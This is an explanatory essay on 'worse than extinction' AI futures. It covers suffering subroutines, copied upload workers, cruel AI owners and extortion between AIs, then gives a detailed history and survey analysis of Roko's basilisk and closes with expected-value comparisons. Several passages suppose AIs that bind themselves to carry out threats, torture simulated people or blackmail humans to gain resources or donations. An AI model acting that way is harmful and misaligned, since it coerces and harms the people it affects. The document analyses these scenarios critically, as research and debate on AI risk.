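A subroutine is a set of instructions that does one job within a larger program. In *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, Tomasik uses the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of a larger system that might count as suffering, mostly parts too simple to speak up for themselves.

Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence that needed worker robots or software agents might make them capable of pain, if that was the most efficient way to control them. Pain guides behaviour in a wide variety of animals, and the fact that evolution arrived at it suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. The workers might also feel little pleasure. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as when fear makes an animal flee, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build up skills and friendships. An AI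 that wanted its workers to avoid damage but did not want them to accumulate resources of their own might make them able to feel fear but not joy.

The argument from evolution is suggestive but not strong, because evolution can only modify what already exists and an engineer has more freedom. Sotala and Gloor themselves mention the philosopher David Pearce's proposal for minds that run on "gradients of bliss". Such minds would respond to differences between good feelings and never need to suffer.

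A machine can also learn from its mistakes without negative rewards. Suppose a program receives +5 for a right move and −8 for a wrong one. Adding 10 to both gives +15 and +2. If every run has 100 moves, each plan gains 1,000 points, so the ranking of the plans stays the same and the program behaves as before. Tomasik concludes that we cannot tell from the sign of a reward whether a program feels pleasure or pain. This makes it harder to show whether an AI's workers would suffer.

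In *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik considers the objection that an AI's parts have no need to compete or suffer because they all serve the same goal. He replies that an AI might still find competition useful. To study string theory, for example, it might set up several research teams and give more computing power to those that produced better results. The teams might be enough like people to deserve concern. The AI could reward a discovery with pleasure or with temporary relief from discomfort. If both worked about equally well, Tomasik thinks humane designers could make a difference by choosing pleasure.

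He also suggests a way to value a system when several descriptions fit it to different degrees:

value of the system = sum of (value of each description × how well it fits)

Suppose that seriously frustrating a person's goals has a value of −100, and that "a being with frustrated goals" fits a small program only to a degree of one in a million. If other descriptions of the program have no moral value, each such program contributes −0.0001, and a trillion of them contribute −100 million. These figures are invented, and the total depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows how to measure. Tomasik is undecided whether simple programs deserve much weight or almost none. He notes that two electrons repelling each other could also be said to want to be further apart, and that if this counted, fundamental physics would matter far more than any software.

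Mind crime and suffering subroutines are possible only if computations can be conscious. Mind crime requires only that a very detailed simulation of a human feels what a human would feel. Suffering subroutines require the stronger assumption that much simpler processes can feel too. If consciousness depends on living tissue, neither can happen in a computer, and uploads would work without feeling anything. Cruel people and hostile AIs could still harm biological bodies.

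### Workers who can be copied

Bostrom observes in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that an extra copy of an upload would cost almost nothing apart from the hardware. Hanson worked out the effect on wages. Suppose an upload costs $1 an hour to run and employers pay $20 an hour for its work. Its owner makes $19 an hour from every copy and so creates more, and the extra labour pushes wages down towards $1. The result is an enormous population that earns just enough to keep running.

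Hanson does not think this would be a disaster. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he expects uploads to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. He argues that poverty is not the same as misery, since most people in history lived close to subsistence and still found their lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor describe a study of people in the slums of Calcutta that gives this some support. The residents were less satisfied with their lives than richer people, but more satisfied than an outsider might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son and was glad that he would soon have a job at a bakery. However, the study mainly measured satisfaction, not how often people feel bad. An upload's owner might also see no reason to provide it with a family.

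Bostrom objects that nobody can be sure happy minds are always the most productive. He imagines an upload whose work is like running on a steep treadmill, with no break until it dies more than 49 years later. If a contented copy produced 100 units a day and an anxious one produced 103, owners who used contented copies could go out of business in a fiercely competitive market. If the figures were reversed, competition would favour contentment just as strongly. Sotala and Gloor therefore say that Hanson's optimism relies on economic pressure happening to favour well-being. The uploads' legal position also matters, because it determines whether they can resign or switch themselves off.

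Efficiency could also remove the suffering. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by Ben West that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People keep animals in factory farms because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they may stop if growing meat from cells becomes cheaper. Industrial machines likewise reduced the demand for slaves. If software without feelings could do an upload's job for less, owners would have no reason to use the upload.

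A superintelligence might have no use for human workers. LessWrong members debated this in 2010, in a thread about AI researcher Ben Goertzel's critique *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). One member appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 chips or write 1,000 reports in a day, while a person can make one chip or write ten reports. The AI gives up one chip for each report it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip, so both gain if the AI buys reports from the person for half a chip each.

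Others replied that the principle assumes the AI can't take its trading partner apart and build a better one. The AI might also lose more by waiting for a slow human than it gained from the work. One member wrote that his complete submission was "worth less to a non-friendly AI than my spleen". These replies are convincing for a superintelligence with complete control. An economy of miserable uploads is more likely before such a machine exists, or if no single machine is in charge.

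In a 2008 debate on their blog, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long that period might last. Hanson doubted that a small team with a self-improving technology would suddenly take over the world. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 but lost most of its funding a few years later. Yudkowsky thought the rise of the human brain was a better comparison, because an AI could use each improvement to make the next.

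If Yudkowsky was right, the uploads' economy might last only a couple of years, though it would feel far longer to uploads running faster than a brain. Engineers have since built capable AI systems without copying anyone's brain, so uploads may never be the cheapest workers. Vinge also imagined minds embedded in a larger one and fitted to a single task, and these would not depend on uploading.

### People who want others to suffer

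A superintelligence with no cruel aims could still serve someone who had them. Sotala and Gloor note that Roman crowds watched gladiators fight for entertainment, and that many people today still want criminals to suffer. With better technology, a society could keep its prisoners alive indefinitely to keep punishing them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo locked defectors in cargo crates and gave them electric shocks, which shows that organised groups can be as cruel as individuals. Computer game players might also cause suffering without thinking of themselves as cruel, if the characters they killed were conscious.

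Sotala and Gloor also consider an AI that gives everyone alive a planet or galaxy and imposes no rules on what they do there. They think some people would almost certainly use theirs for widespread cruelty. If eight billion people each received a galaxy and one in 100,000 turned it into a torture chamber, there would be 80,000 such galaxies. The AI would treat every existing human equally, much like the CEV that Yudkowsky imagined serving a mostly selfish population.

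The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, doubts that an evil genius could use robots for mass destruction. Such a person would need a desire for pointless murder and a talent for invention, and would have to recruit a competent team that kept the secret. The plan would also have to avoid detection, betrayal and bad luck. This is a good argument against the threat from a lone inventor, but a ruler already has a staff and could seize an AI that someone else had built. Past tyrants depended on soldiers and jailers, who could refuse to obey. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would need far fewer accomplices, and one who had been uploaded might never die. But the AI's designers would first have to solve the difficult problem of making it obey.

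Carl Shulman, another contributor to the 2008 debate, has argued that cruelty would probably not outweigh everything else. If a unit of energy can produce as much pleasure as pain, even a slight tendency towards kindness could make the total positive. For example, a civilisation that spent 1% of its energy on producing the greatest possible pleasure and 0.1% on the greatest possible suffering would create ten times as much pleasure as suffering. That may be a good reason to think the future would be better than extinction, but it wouldn't help those who suffer.

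A LessWrong member asked whether a Singularity through uploads was more likely to end worse than extinction than one through AI. The member reasoned that an unfriendly AI would probably just wipe out humanity, but uploads might not. The member made an exception for Hanson's picture of a future of hard competition in space, which did not seem much worse than not existing.

The first person to reply said that people had known about the argument since Vinge's essay, but that a failed attempt at Friendly AI might also turn out worse than extinction, particularly because some designs for it closely resembled uploading. The same person added that nobody knew how to account for such considerations except by intuition, which seemed extremely unreliable. Another member said the chance of waking up in a "personal hell-world" was their main reason for not signing up for cryonics, and that progress in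 uploading would make the decision easier.

Members also discussed AIs that acquire their values automatically from human minds. One member thought these were more dangerous than AIs whose programmers wrote the values by hand, and another said this was not obvious. Nobody offered a way to measure the difference in danger. The human motives an upload keeps also include sympathy, which an unfriendly AI would lack.

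### Threats between AIs

Sotala and Gloor also describe an AI that creates suffering minds in order to extort something from an opponent who cares about suffering. To see why it might carry out a threat that harms both sides, suppose that AI A wants resources from AI B, and that the possible outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
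| A makes a threat and B gives in | +10 | −10 |
| A makes a threat, B refuses, and A carries it out | −1 | −100 |

Creating the suffering uses one unit of A's resources, so once B has refused, A would do better to back down. If B expects this, it can safely refuse. A can solve the problem by rewriting its own code beforehand so that it cannot back down. B then loses 10 by giving in or 100 by refusing, so giving in looks sensible.

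But B may have bound itself too. An AI that is known to give in will attract more threats, and it would lose 110 by giving in to eleven of them. B might therefore try to deter threats by rewriting its own code so that it always refuses. If A and B bind themselves before either learns what the other has done, A carries out the threat, although both would have been better off if A had never made it.

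A might take that gamble knowingly. If *p* is the probability that B gives in, A can expect to gain 10*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A would therefore gain on average even if nine out of ten targets refused and it tortured minds after each refusal. The political scientist James Fearon explained wars similarly in 1995. Two states that would both prefer a settlement may still fight, because each hides how strong or determined it is, or because neither can trust the other to keep the agreement.

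Researchers have since looked for ways to make such failures less harmful. In 2021 the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied people who have representatives, such as AIs, bargain for them. They showed that these people can sometimes agree to have their representatives treat a less harmful outcome as if it were the destructive conflict. If the bargaining then breaks down, the damage is smaller, and nobody is worse off than under the original instructions. But both sides have to agree to the arrangement, and each representative must take the substitute outcome as seriously as the real conflict.

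Yudkowsky's warning about extortion also applies to simpler goals. Sotala and Gloor discuss several safeguards, including a simple backup goal that takes over if an AI's main goal fails. They warn against making the reduction of suffering the backup goal, because other superintelligences could then gain by threatening to create suffering.

The danger requires at least two AIs of comparable power, since an AI with no rivals has nobody worth threatening. Very capable AIs might also inspect each other's code before making binding commitments. An AI would then see that its rival never gives in, and would have no reason to make the threat. Some LessWrong members came to fear threats against people alive today, who cannot inspect the code of a machine that does not yet exist.

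### How much has to go wrong

The four sources of suffering can be compared by listing the main conditions for each.

| Source | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Simulations and subroutines | Computations can suffer; the AI has a use for many that do; its goals do not rule them out |
| Workers | Uploads can suffer; they are cheaper than software without feelings; misery does not make them less profitable; they cannot leave |
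| Cruel people | The AI obeys its owner; the owner wants others to suffer; nobody can stop the owner |
| Threats | At least two AIs have comparable power; one of them cares about suffering; another binds itself to a threat; the target refuses anyway |

The likelihood of each source of suffering depends more on what its conditions are than on how many it has. Suffering in simulations and subroutines would require the fewest human mistakes, because no designer can change whether computations can suffer, and an AI that ignores suffering would automatically meet the third condition. Suffering among workers would require human-like minds to stay competitive, which looks doubtful once better software exists. Suffering from threats would require a failure of bargaining that both sides have good reason to avoid.

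Cruel people are the only source of vast suffering that becomes more dangerous as engineers get better at making AI obedient. They and those who make threats could also cause the worst suffering for each victim, because they gain from making it severe. An AI that runs simulations to learn something doesn't gain from making them painful, and many of the beings it simulates might hardly suffer.

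## How did Roko's basilisk turn the idea into a personal threat?

In July 2010 a LessWrong member who posted as Roko described a threat that a future Friendly AI might make against people alive then, before the AI existed. It would target people who already worried about the dangers of AI but had not given enough money to reduce them, including some of his readers.

### The post and its deletion

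Yudkowsky removed the post, but long passages survive on two wiki pages titled *Roko's basilisk*, one on LessWrong and one on RationalWiki. RationalWiki is a site critical of pseudoscience, and its editors plainly dislike LessWrong, but the two pages agree on the main events.

On 22 July Roko wrote about people who believed that the Singularity Institute's work was the most important in the world but could not give it everything without neglecting the people they loved. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave them. The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which raised an "ominous possibility". If the Singularity went well, the resulting superintelligence might already have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about existential risk and had not given 100% of their disposable income to reduce it. The prospect of punishment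 would lead people to give more, making a good Singularity more likely. People who had ignored the problem would enjoy the new world, while the less generous half of those who had worked on it might find it "a living hell".

Roko thought that an AI carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might do this. He called it unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". He added that one person at the institute had worried about it so much that they had terrible nightmares.

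Roko's way out was to buy a lottery ticket. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of him would win. He reasoned that if he had firmly resolved to give the winnings to AI research, he would have kept his side of the bargain. This would not have raised much money, since lotteries pay out less than they take in.

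Roko also wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out punishing people who had tried to help. When another member said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he sided with the mob.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot. In capital letters, he told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because that was the only thing that could give such machines a motive to carry out the threat. He then deleted the post and the whole discussion. He wrote that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would be reason enough to remove it even if nothing in it was true. He also banned the subject, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

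Roko deleted his other posts and left. When he came back briefly a few months later, he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. Carl Shulman, his former roommate in Oxford, said the post was based on garbled versions of work they had discussed.

### The argument and its assumptions

By the time the AI exists, people have already given their money or kept it, and hurting them cannot change that, so the threat seems at first to make no sense. Roko got around this with timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had proposed to solve a different problem.

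In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, players consider only what their choice causes. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so both defect and end up with $1 each. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong answer when the players are exact copies of each other. Copies will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each, and under timeless decision theory they cooperate. This doesn't depend on either copy influencing the other, so they could do it even if they lived centuries apart.

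Roko applied the same reasoning to blackmail. Suppose that Alice has read the source code of Bob, an AI that nobody has built yet. She sees that Bob will do things she hates unless she leaves it a large sum of money. If Bob followed causal decision theory, it would not carry out the threat, because she would already have made her decision, and she could see that in the code too. Under timeless decision theory, Bob can treat Alice's accurate model of it as something like a copy. Her prediction matches whatever Bob decides, so Bob can get her to pay by being the kind of AI that carries out its threats.

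With Bob as the Friendly AI and Alice as a donor, the argument has five steps.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 1. Somebody builds a benevolent superintelligence. | The project succeeds, and the AI's idea of benevolence allows it to harm a few people for the good of many. |
| 2. The AI would prefer to have existed sooner. | It counts deaths before its arrival as losses that it could have prevented. |
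| 3. Some people foresee that it will punish those who knew and did not help enough. | A human can predict a superintelligence's policy accurately, and will act on the prediction. |
| 4. The AI carries out the punishment. | Its decision theory tells it to keep a threat that can no longer influence anyone. |
| 5. If the people have died, it punishes simulated copies of them. | Enough information survives to rebuild them, simulations can suffer, and people have reason to fear a copy's pain as their own. |

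The last step matters only for people who die before the AI arrives. Someone who expected the Singularity in their lifetime could fear the punishment without holding any view about copies.

Roko's scenario assumes that the AI's designers succeeded, whereas a near miss or a sign flip results from a design mistake. The AI's concern for human life gives it a motive for torture. About 150,000 people die every day, or 104 a minute. If a larger donation from one person would have brought the AI into existence a minute earlier, and if the AI could have prevented all the deaths in that minute, it might blame that person's stinginess for about a hundred deaths. An AI that simply weighed total harm against total benefit could consider torturing one person justified if it prevented that loss.

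Roko's argument changes the case for supporting research on Friendly AI because it makes even a well-designed machine a threat. A donor who believed it would have to fear the project they were paying for, rather than see it as the remedy for badly designed machines. In a LessWrong discussion a few months later, one member wrote that they would rather see "the universe being paperclipped" than support the institute, if supporting it meant they might be tortured for the rest of time.

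### Would the threat work?

The first reply is that punishment would gain the AI nothing. To test it, let *B* be the value to the AI of one more person helping, and *c* the cost of punishing someone who doesn't. Let *q*₀ be the chance that a person helps if the AI is not going to punish anyone, and *q*₁ the chance if it is. Compared with never punishing, the policy of punishing is worth

(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*B* − (1 − *q*₁)*c*

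Suppose *B* is 100 and *c* is 1. If the policy raises the chance of help from 10% to 30%, it is worth 20 − 0.7 = 19.3, so the AI has a reason to adopt it. If the policy doesn't change anyone's behaviour, the chance stays at 10%, the first term is zero, and the policy is worth −0.9.

Fear makes *q*₁ larger than *q*₀ only if people are more frightened when the AI really will punish them than when it will not. Alice can tell the difference because she has Bob's source code, but nobody has the source code of a superintelligence that does not exist. If people are equally afraid in both cases, the AI has already received whatever benefit their fear could bring, and it would gain nothing more by torturing anyone.

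Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that a blackmailing AI would much prefer people to believe its threat without having to use any resources to carry it out. Two AIs that knew a great deal about each other might be able to rule out such a bluff. But as far as he knew, nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. This seems the most damaging objection, because it applies whether or not people are terrified.

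Another reply is that people can ignore the threat. If someone would behave the same way whatever the AI threatened, *q*₁ again equals *q*₀ and the threat is wasted effort. Yudkowsky recommended this in his angry 2010 comment, where he told readers to accept deals that benefit both sides and ignore all blackmail. He has since illustrated a softer version with a game in which two players divide $10. One demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. If the other agrees slightly less than five times in six, the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average, so it does no better than asking for half.

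Decision theorists have not proved that this advice works in general. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, nobody has shown that agents following theories like Yudkowsky's would give in to blackmail, or formally defined an arrangement free of it. An anxious person may also find it hard to ignore a threat, but this matters less because an AI has nothing to gain from punishing someone who cannot detect its real policy.

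Another objection is that other possible AIs might punish the opposite behaviour. In *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, a 2014 thread on the general discussion site MetaFilter, one user suggested an AI that did not want to exist and punished the people who had helped to create it. Yudkowsky had also said in the original discussion that an opposing AI was just as easy to imagine. Roko accepted this objection in 2020. Critics had long used it against Pascal's wager.

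The two dangers cancel out exactly only if they are equally likely, and an AI that resents being created does seem less natural than one that is glad of it. But the objection also works with AIs that want to exist. A LessWrong member proposed two such AIs that hate each other and would each punish anyone who had helped the other. A donor in 2010 could not know which project would succeed, so giving money to one might be as dangerous as giving nothing.

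The last reply is that a benevolent AI would not torture people. Yudkowsky put the probability that a Friendly AI would do so at about zero, and said that if he expected it of some design, he would build a different AI. In the formula, benevolence makes *c* much larger because the AI also counts the victim's suffering. If *c* is 50 instead of 1, the policy's value falls from 19.3 to 20 − 35 = −15, even though people can predict it perfectly. The AI could also get the same help without making anyone suffer by promising to reward those who contributed, since people who could foresee a punishment could also foresee a reward.

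Yudkowsky was perhaps too confident about this. In 2004 he had admitted that a CEV might do terrible things if humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be unkind. With a large enough *B*, a machine that only added up benefits could still punish people. But most people think it wrong to torture someone for having donated too little, and an AI that ignored this would have missed part of what humanity values, which would make Roko's machine a near miss after all.

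Critics also questioned who would suffer. RationalWiki's editors argue that the AI could not rebuild a dead person accurately, because most of the information would no longer exist. Some MetaFilter users said they would not care what happened to a copy. Another replied that a person cannot be sure of not already being the copy. Somebody objected that a torturer would be unlikely to have simulated 35 dull years first. Refusing to identify with a copy makes the threat less personal, but the copy would still suffer, and an altruist might give money to prevent that. The novelist Charles Stross questioned whether anyone alive would deserve the blame. If the superintelligence emerged from a long series of self-improving machines, he thought, punishing today's humans for its late arrival would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

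### How the story grew

The post got its name because a LessWrong reader compared it to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which an image called a basilisk destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it. Slepnev, who later described the pit around Friendly AI, was the first to write "Roko's basilisk", in early 2011. By then members could not discuss the argument openly on LessWrong, and for several years most outsiders learned about it from RationalWiki.

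Roko argued that a CEV machine would torture people who didn't pay, and that nobody should therefore build one. Many retellings turned this into an appeal for money, as if he had told people to pay or be tortured. Others left out what made the argument unusual, which was that the AI would leave most of humanity alone. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, an all-powerful AI might punish "us" for eternity if we do not help to create it. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post, correctly describes the AI as benevolent and acknowledges that it is unclear how seriously LessWrong took the idea.

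The reported harm to readers also grew. Roko mentioned one person with nightmares, who had been worried before Roko posted anything, and Yudkowsky's notice referred to psychological damage to "at least some readers". A 2014 *Slate* article, quoted in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, claimed that several LessWrong users had nightmares and that Roko had brought them "to the point of breakdown". The surviving messages support the claim that some people were distressed, but are less specific about how many and how badly.

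Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought Roko's version of the idea was right, though many people assumed he deleted the post because he believed it. He explained that he was shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would make AIs torture anyone who read it, had immediately published it. He also feared that some other version might be right, and saw no benefit in exposing anyone to it. His 2010 comment mostly fits this account, since he warned about "distant superintelligences" in general and never agreed that a CEV would punish donors. But his critics were right that the post alarmed him, since he also wrote that it "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

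The ban was a mistake, whatever Yudkowsky's reasons. Shulman thought the deletion had led more people to read the argument, and he said Yudkowsky recognised this. In protest, one member threatened to respond to each censored post by sending emails that might slightly increase existential risk. The moderators were also deleting the counterarguments, which frightened readers most needed to see.

Outsiders mostly laughed. MetaFilter users compared LessWrong to a religion with its own scriptures, although one said it was unfair to judge a community by its worst episode. The basilisk later appeared in comics, television series and pop songs, and the academic article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats it as a form of implicit religion.

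### Jokes about torture, and a disagreement between roommates

By the end of July 2010, some LessWrong members had lost patience with the subject. One opened a mock "monthly thread" for "arbitrarily contrived scenarios" in which somebody is tortured for an unimaginable number of years, with a limit of five scenarios per person. The introduction called this "the most rational and non-obnoxious way to think about incentives and disincentives". The joke was a complaint that members kept bringing up extreme torture whenever they discussed how people should make choices.

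The scenario in which a cosmic ray flips an AI's sign bit came from this thread. Slepnev contributed a kinder one, in which a Friendly AI regrets all the suffering in history and runs simulations of the past where it prevents each disaster. He asked whether someone about to suffer should expect a rescue, and whether someone who had already suffered should conclude that nobody would ever build a Friendly AI. He meant to make both the fears and the hopes about future superintelligences look absurd. Anyone who worries that an AI will recreate them for punishment has to explain why it would not recreate them to prevent their suffering.

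The habit that the thread mocked had a purpose. Later that year Roko wrote that a senior member of the Singularity Institute had once criticised him for not being prepared, in theory, to undergo torture or rape for the cause. Shulman replied that Roko was thinking of a private conversation with him. He said they had been using thought experiments to find out what they valued, and had chosen outcomes with some emotional force because abstract ones reveal less. Shulman said he had wanted Roko to stop claiming to be more altruistic than he was, and had not been asking for sacrifices.

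He also recalled that they disagreed about how bad torture, humiliation and death were relative to one another. Of the three, Shulman was least willing to risk death, while Roko gave relatively more weight to torture and humiliation, and Shulman had teased him about it. They were comparing risks in imaginary dilemmas, not weighing death against endless torture. Still, a threat of torture would presumably have troubled Roko more than it troubled Shulman, who knew the arguments at least as well.

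### How many people were frightened?

For years, accounts of how many LessWrong members took the basilisk seriously relied on anecdotes. Gwern Branwen, a writer and regular on the site, said that only a few did. Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take it seriously.

Better evidence came in 2016, when the LessWrong Diaspora Survey first asked about the basilisk. Of the 3,083 people who responded to the survey, 1,469 said whether Roko's argument was correct. Of those, 75 (5.1%) said yes, 23.1% accepted the argument but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 71.8% rejected it. The 5.1% may be too high, because some people give absurd answers to any survey, and eight of the 75 said elsewhere that they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was. It could also be too low if believers avoided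 the question.

More people had felt anxious about the basilisk than believed the argument. Of the 1,606 people who answered that question, 79.4% said they had never felt anxious about it, 8.8% said they had, and another 11.8% said they had, but only because they worried about everything. At the time of the survey, 1.8% were worried about it, and another 3.7% were worried about it along with everything else.

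Most respondents who reported worrying did so only briefly. When the organisers asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 804 people gave a length of time, and 711 of them (88%) chose an hour or less. The other 93 had worried for a day or more, including 13 who had worried for at least a month. Only 331 people had earlier reported any anxiety, so some of the 804 probably counted time they spent just thinking about the puzzle.

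The *Slate* article had suggested that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about it, but the increase was much larger for people with anxiety disorders and especially for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for LessWrong as a whole, and the survey would have missed people who had left because of the episode.

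The survey is also relevant to the accusation that the institute profited from the fear. Believers were about twice as likely as others to have donated, but they gave only about 5% of the total, roughly their share of the respondents. People who worry about AI in general are more likely to donate and to find the basilisk disturbing, so the higher donation rate does not show that anyone donated to escape punishment.

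A small number of people suffered much more than these averages suggest. Some tried to find ways to erase the traces of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct them. Others wrote to RationalWiki's editors, saying that they knew the idea was silly but could not stop worrying about it and were not allowed to discuss it on LessWrong. One editor created a separate article about the basilisk because there were too many messages to answer individually. The editors advised these readers to spend time with people who had no interest in such arguments, and to see a therapist if the anxiety continued, since therapists are used to treating fears that patients already know are unreasonable.

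## How likely must it be before it should change what anyone does?

Someone who rejects Roko's scenario may still think that a near miss, a cruel owner or a threat between AIs could leave people worse off than dead. Whether that should affect a decision depends on how likely such a future is, how bad it would be, and what would happen otherwise.

### Three outcomes

Suppose that building a superintelligence can end in three ways. Everyone may die, which counts as 0. The future may be good, with value +G and probability *g*, or worse than extinction, with value −H and probability *h*. On average, building the AI is then worth

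*g*G − *h*H

so it beats certain extinction only if *g*G > *h*H, which is the same as H/G < *g*/*h*. If a good future is 20 times as likely as a hellish one, the gamble is worth taking unless the hell is more than 20 times as bad as the good future is good. A LessWrong member put the rule in words. Preventing extinction serves your own values only if the happiness you expect in the future, relative to the suffering, exceeds the amount you would need to make up for that suffering. The sum works for one person's future or for everyone's, provided that all the values refer to the same thing.

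For one person, with the invented figures G = 100, *g* = 20% and *h* = 1%, building the AI is worth 20 − 0.01H. That is better than extinction as long as H is below 2,000.

Few real choices have certain extinction as the alternative, although Yudkowsky's 1999 argument for speed came close to assuming it. The person might instead live an ordinary life and die of old age, which could count as +5. Or suppose humanity delays, and the person gets the same ordinary life plus a 30% chance of living to see a later, more careful attempt, which would have a 40% chance of a good outcome and a 0.5% chance of a hellish one. Delay is then worth 5 + 0.3 × (40 − 0.005H) = 17 − 0.0015H.

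| H | Build now | Extinction | Ordinary life | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 0 | 5 | 16.85 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| 10,000 | −80 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The best choice changes from building to delay when H passes about 350, and from delay to never building when H passes 8,000. Someone who compared building only with extinction would build at H = 1,000, even though delay is better. The choice also depends on age, because older people are less likely to live to see the later attempt. With a 90% chance of living that long, delay is worth 41 − 0.0045H and beats building at every value of H, but with a 5% chance, building is better until H reaches about 1,330. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a LessWrong essay, applies this reasoning to ageing political and business leaders. They may favour speed because a fast Singularity is their only chance of living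 for centuries, but the bet looks much worse once it includes a chance of centuries in misery.

People disagree widely about H. If pleasure and pain can be equally intense and last equally long, H equals G. In one LessWrong discussion, a member said they would rather not exist than endure the worst possible suffering for a hundred years, no matter how long the bliss afterwards lasted. On that view, no good future can make up for the bad one, so even a very small *h* is enough to change what someone should do. Another member replied that evolution has made pain more vivid than pleasure in present-day brains, and that future technology could change this. That is true, but the same technology could also make pain worse.

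### The estimates people have given

Most published estimates cover extinction alone or combine it with other very bad outcomes. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces the part about Friendly AI. Karnofsky put the chance of a bad outcome above 90% even if the institute had a formal argument for its design and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He also quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, who had pointed out that cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky's figure does not separate death from anything worse, because by a bad outcome he meant one equivalent to what an unfriendly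 AI would bring about.

One reply in that discussion, which other members attributed to Yudkowsky, did separate them. It said that "most math kills you quietly, neatly, and cleanly", where "math" meant a superintelligence of arbitrary design. The reply made an exception for bargains between AIs too far apart ever to meet. If such bargains were possible, people's fates might range from much worse than death to much better. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities and wanted everyone except specialists to stop speculating about the subject.

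Later surveys gave probabilities, but none for *h*. In the 2021 survey reported in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, people working on AI safety and strategy answered two questions. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. When the results appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, one commenter compared them with earlier estimates and warned that most such figures are not directly comparable, because definitions of the disaster and time periods differ.

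The wording of a survey question can produce strange results. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5%. The median estimate for extinction or something similar from a failure to control AI was 10%, even though that is only one of the ways AI might kill everyone. The organiser suggested that the gap might exist only because different people answered the two questions.

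A forecasting project that compared people worried about AI with sceptics defined existential catastrophe more exactly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future with ten billion tormented people and a large economy would not have counted. More recently, about 60 people at an AI safety summit estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. Disempowered people might be miserable or comfortable, so this figure does not determine *h* either.

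In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the publisher's description, the book argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs will develop "bleak" and "lifeless" goals that conflict with human survival. The scenarios the description mentions all involve extinction. Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), recalls that Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on April Fools' Day 2022, ostensibly as a joke. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), in The New York Times, recounts a first meeting at which, as the reporter remembered it, Yudkowsky said there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him. That leaves at most 0.5% for good and hellish outcomes together. The comparison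 with extinction depends entirely on how that 0.5% is divided between them, which the estimate doesn't specify.

A 2025 LessWrong essay objects to asking people for a single "p(doom)". It divides doom into seven layers, from the loss of any social role for humans to torture by an AI, which it calls "large-finite damnation". Extinction appears in the middle, in two forms. Machines that resemble people might replace humanity, or an AI might turn everything into paperclips. The author thinks the first could preserve about 70% of the future's value.

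The author estimated how likely worthwhile successors are by multiplying guesses such as 80% for consciousness and 90% for a capacity to get bored. The product was 46%, which the author reduced to a third because the list was incomplete. Multiplying the chances that each feature would be absent gave four in ten million for the paperclip future. This second result is misleading because, if machines without consciousness have no welfare, their future could be worthless even if they had every other feature. The author had guessed a 20% chance that they would lack consciousness. The author advised readers to take the numbers "seriously but not literally".

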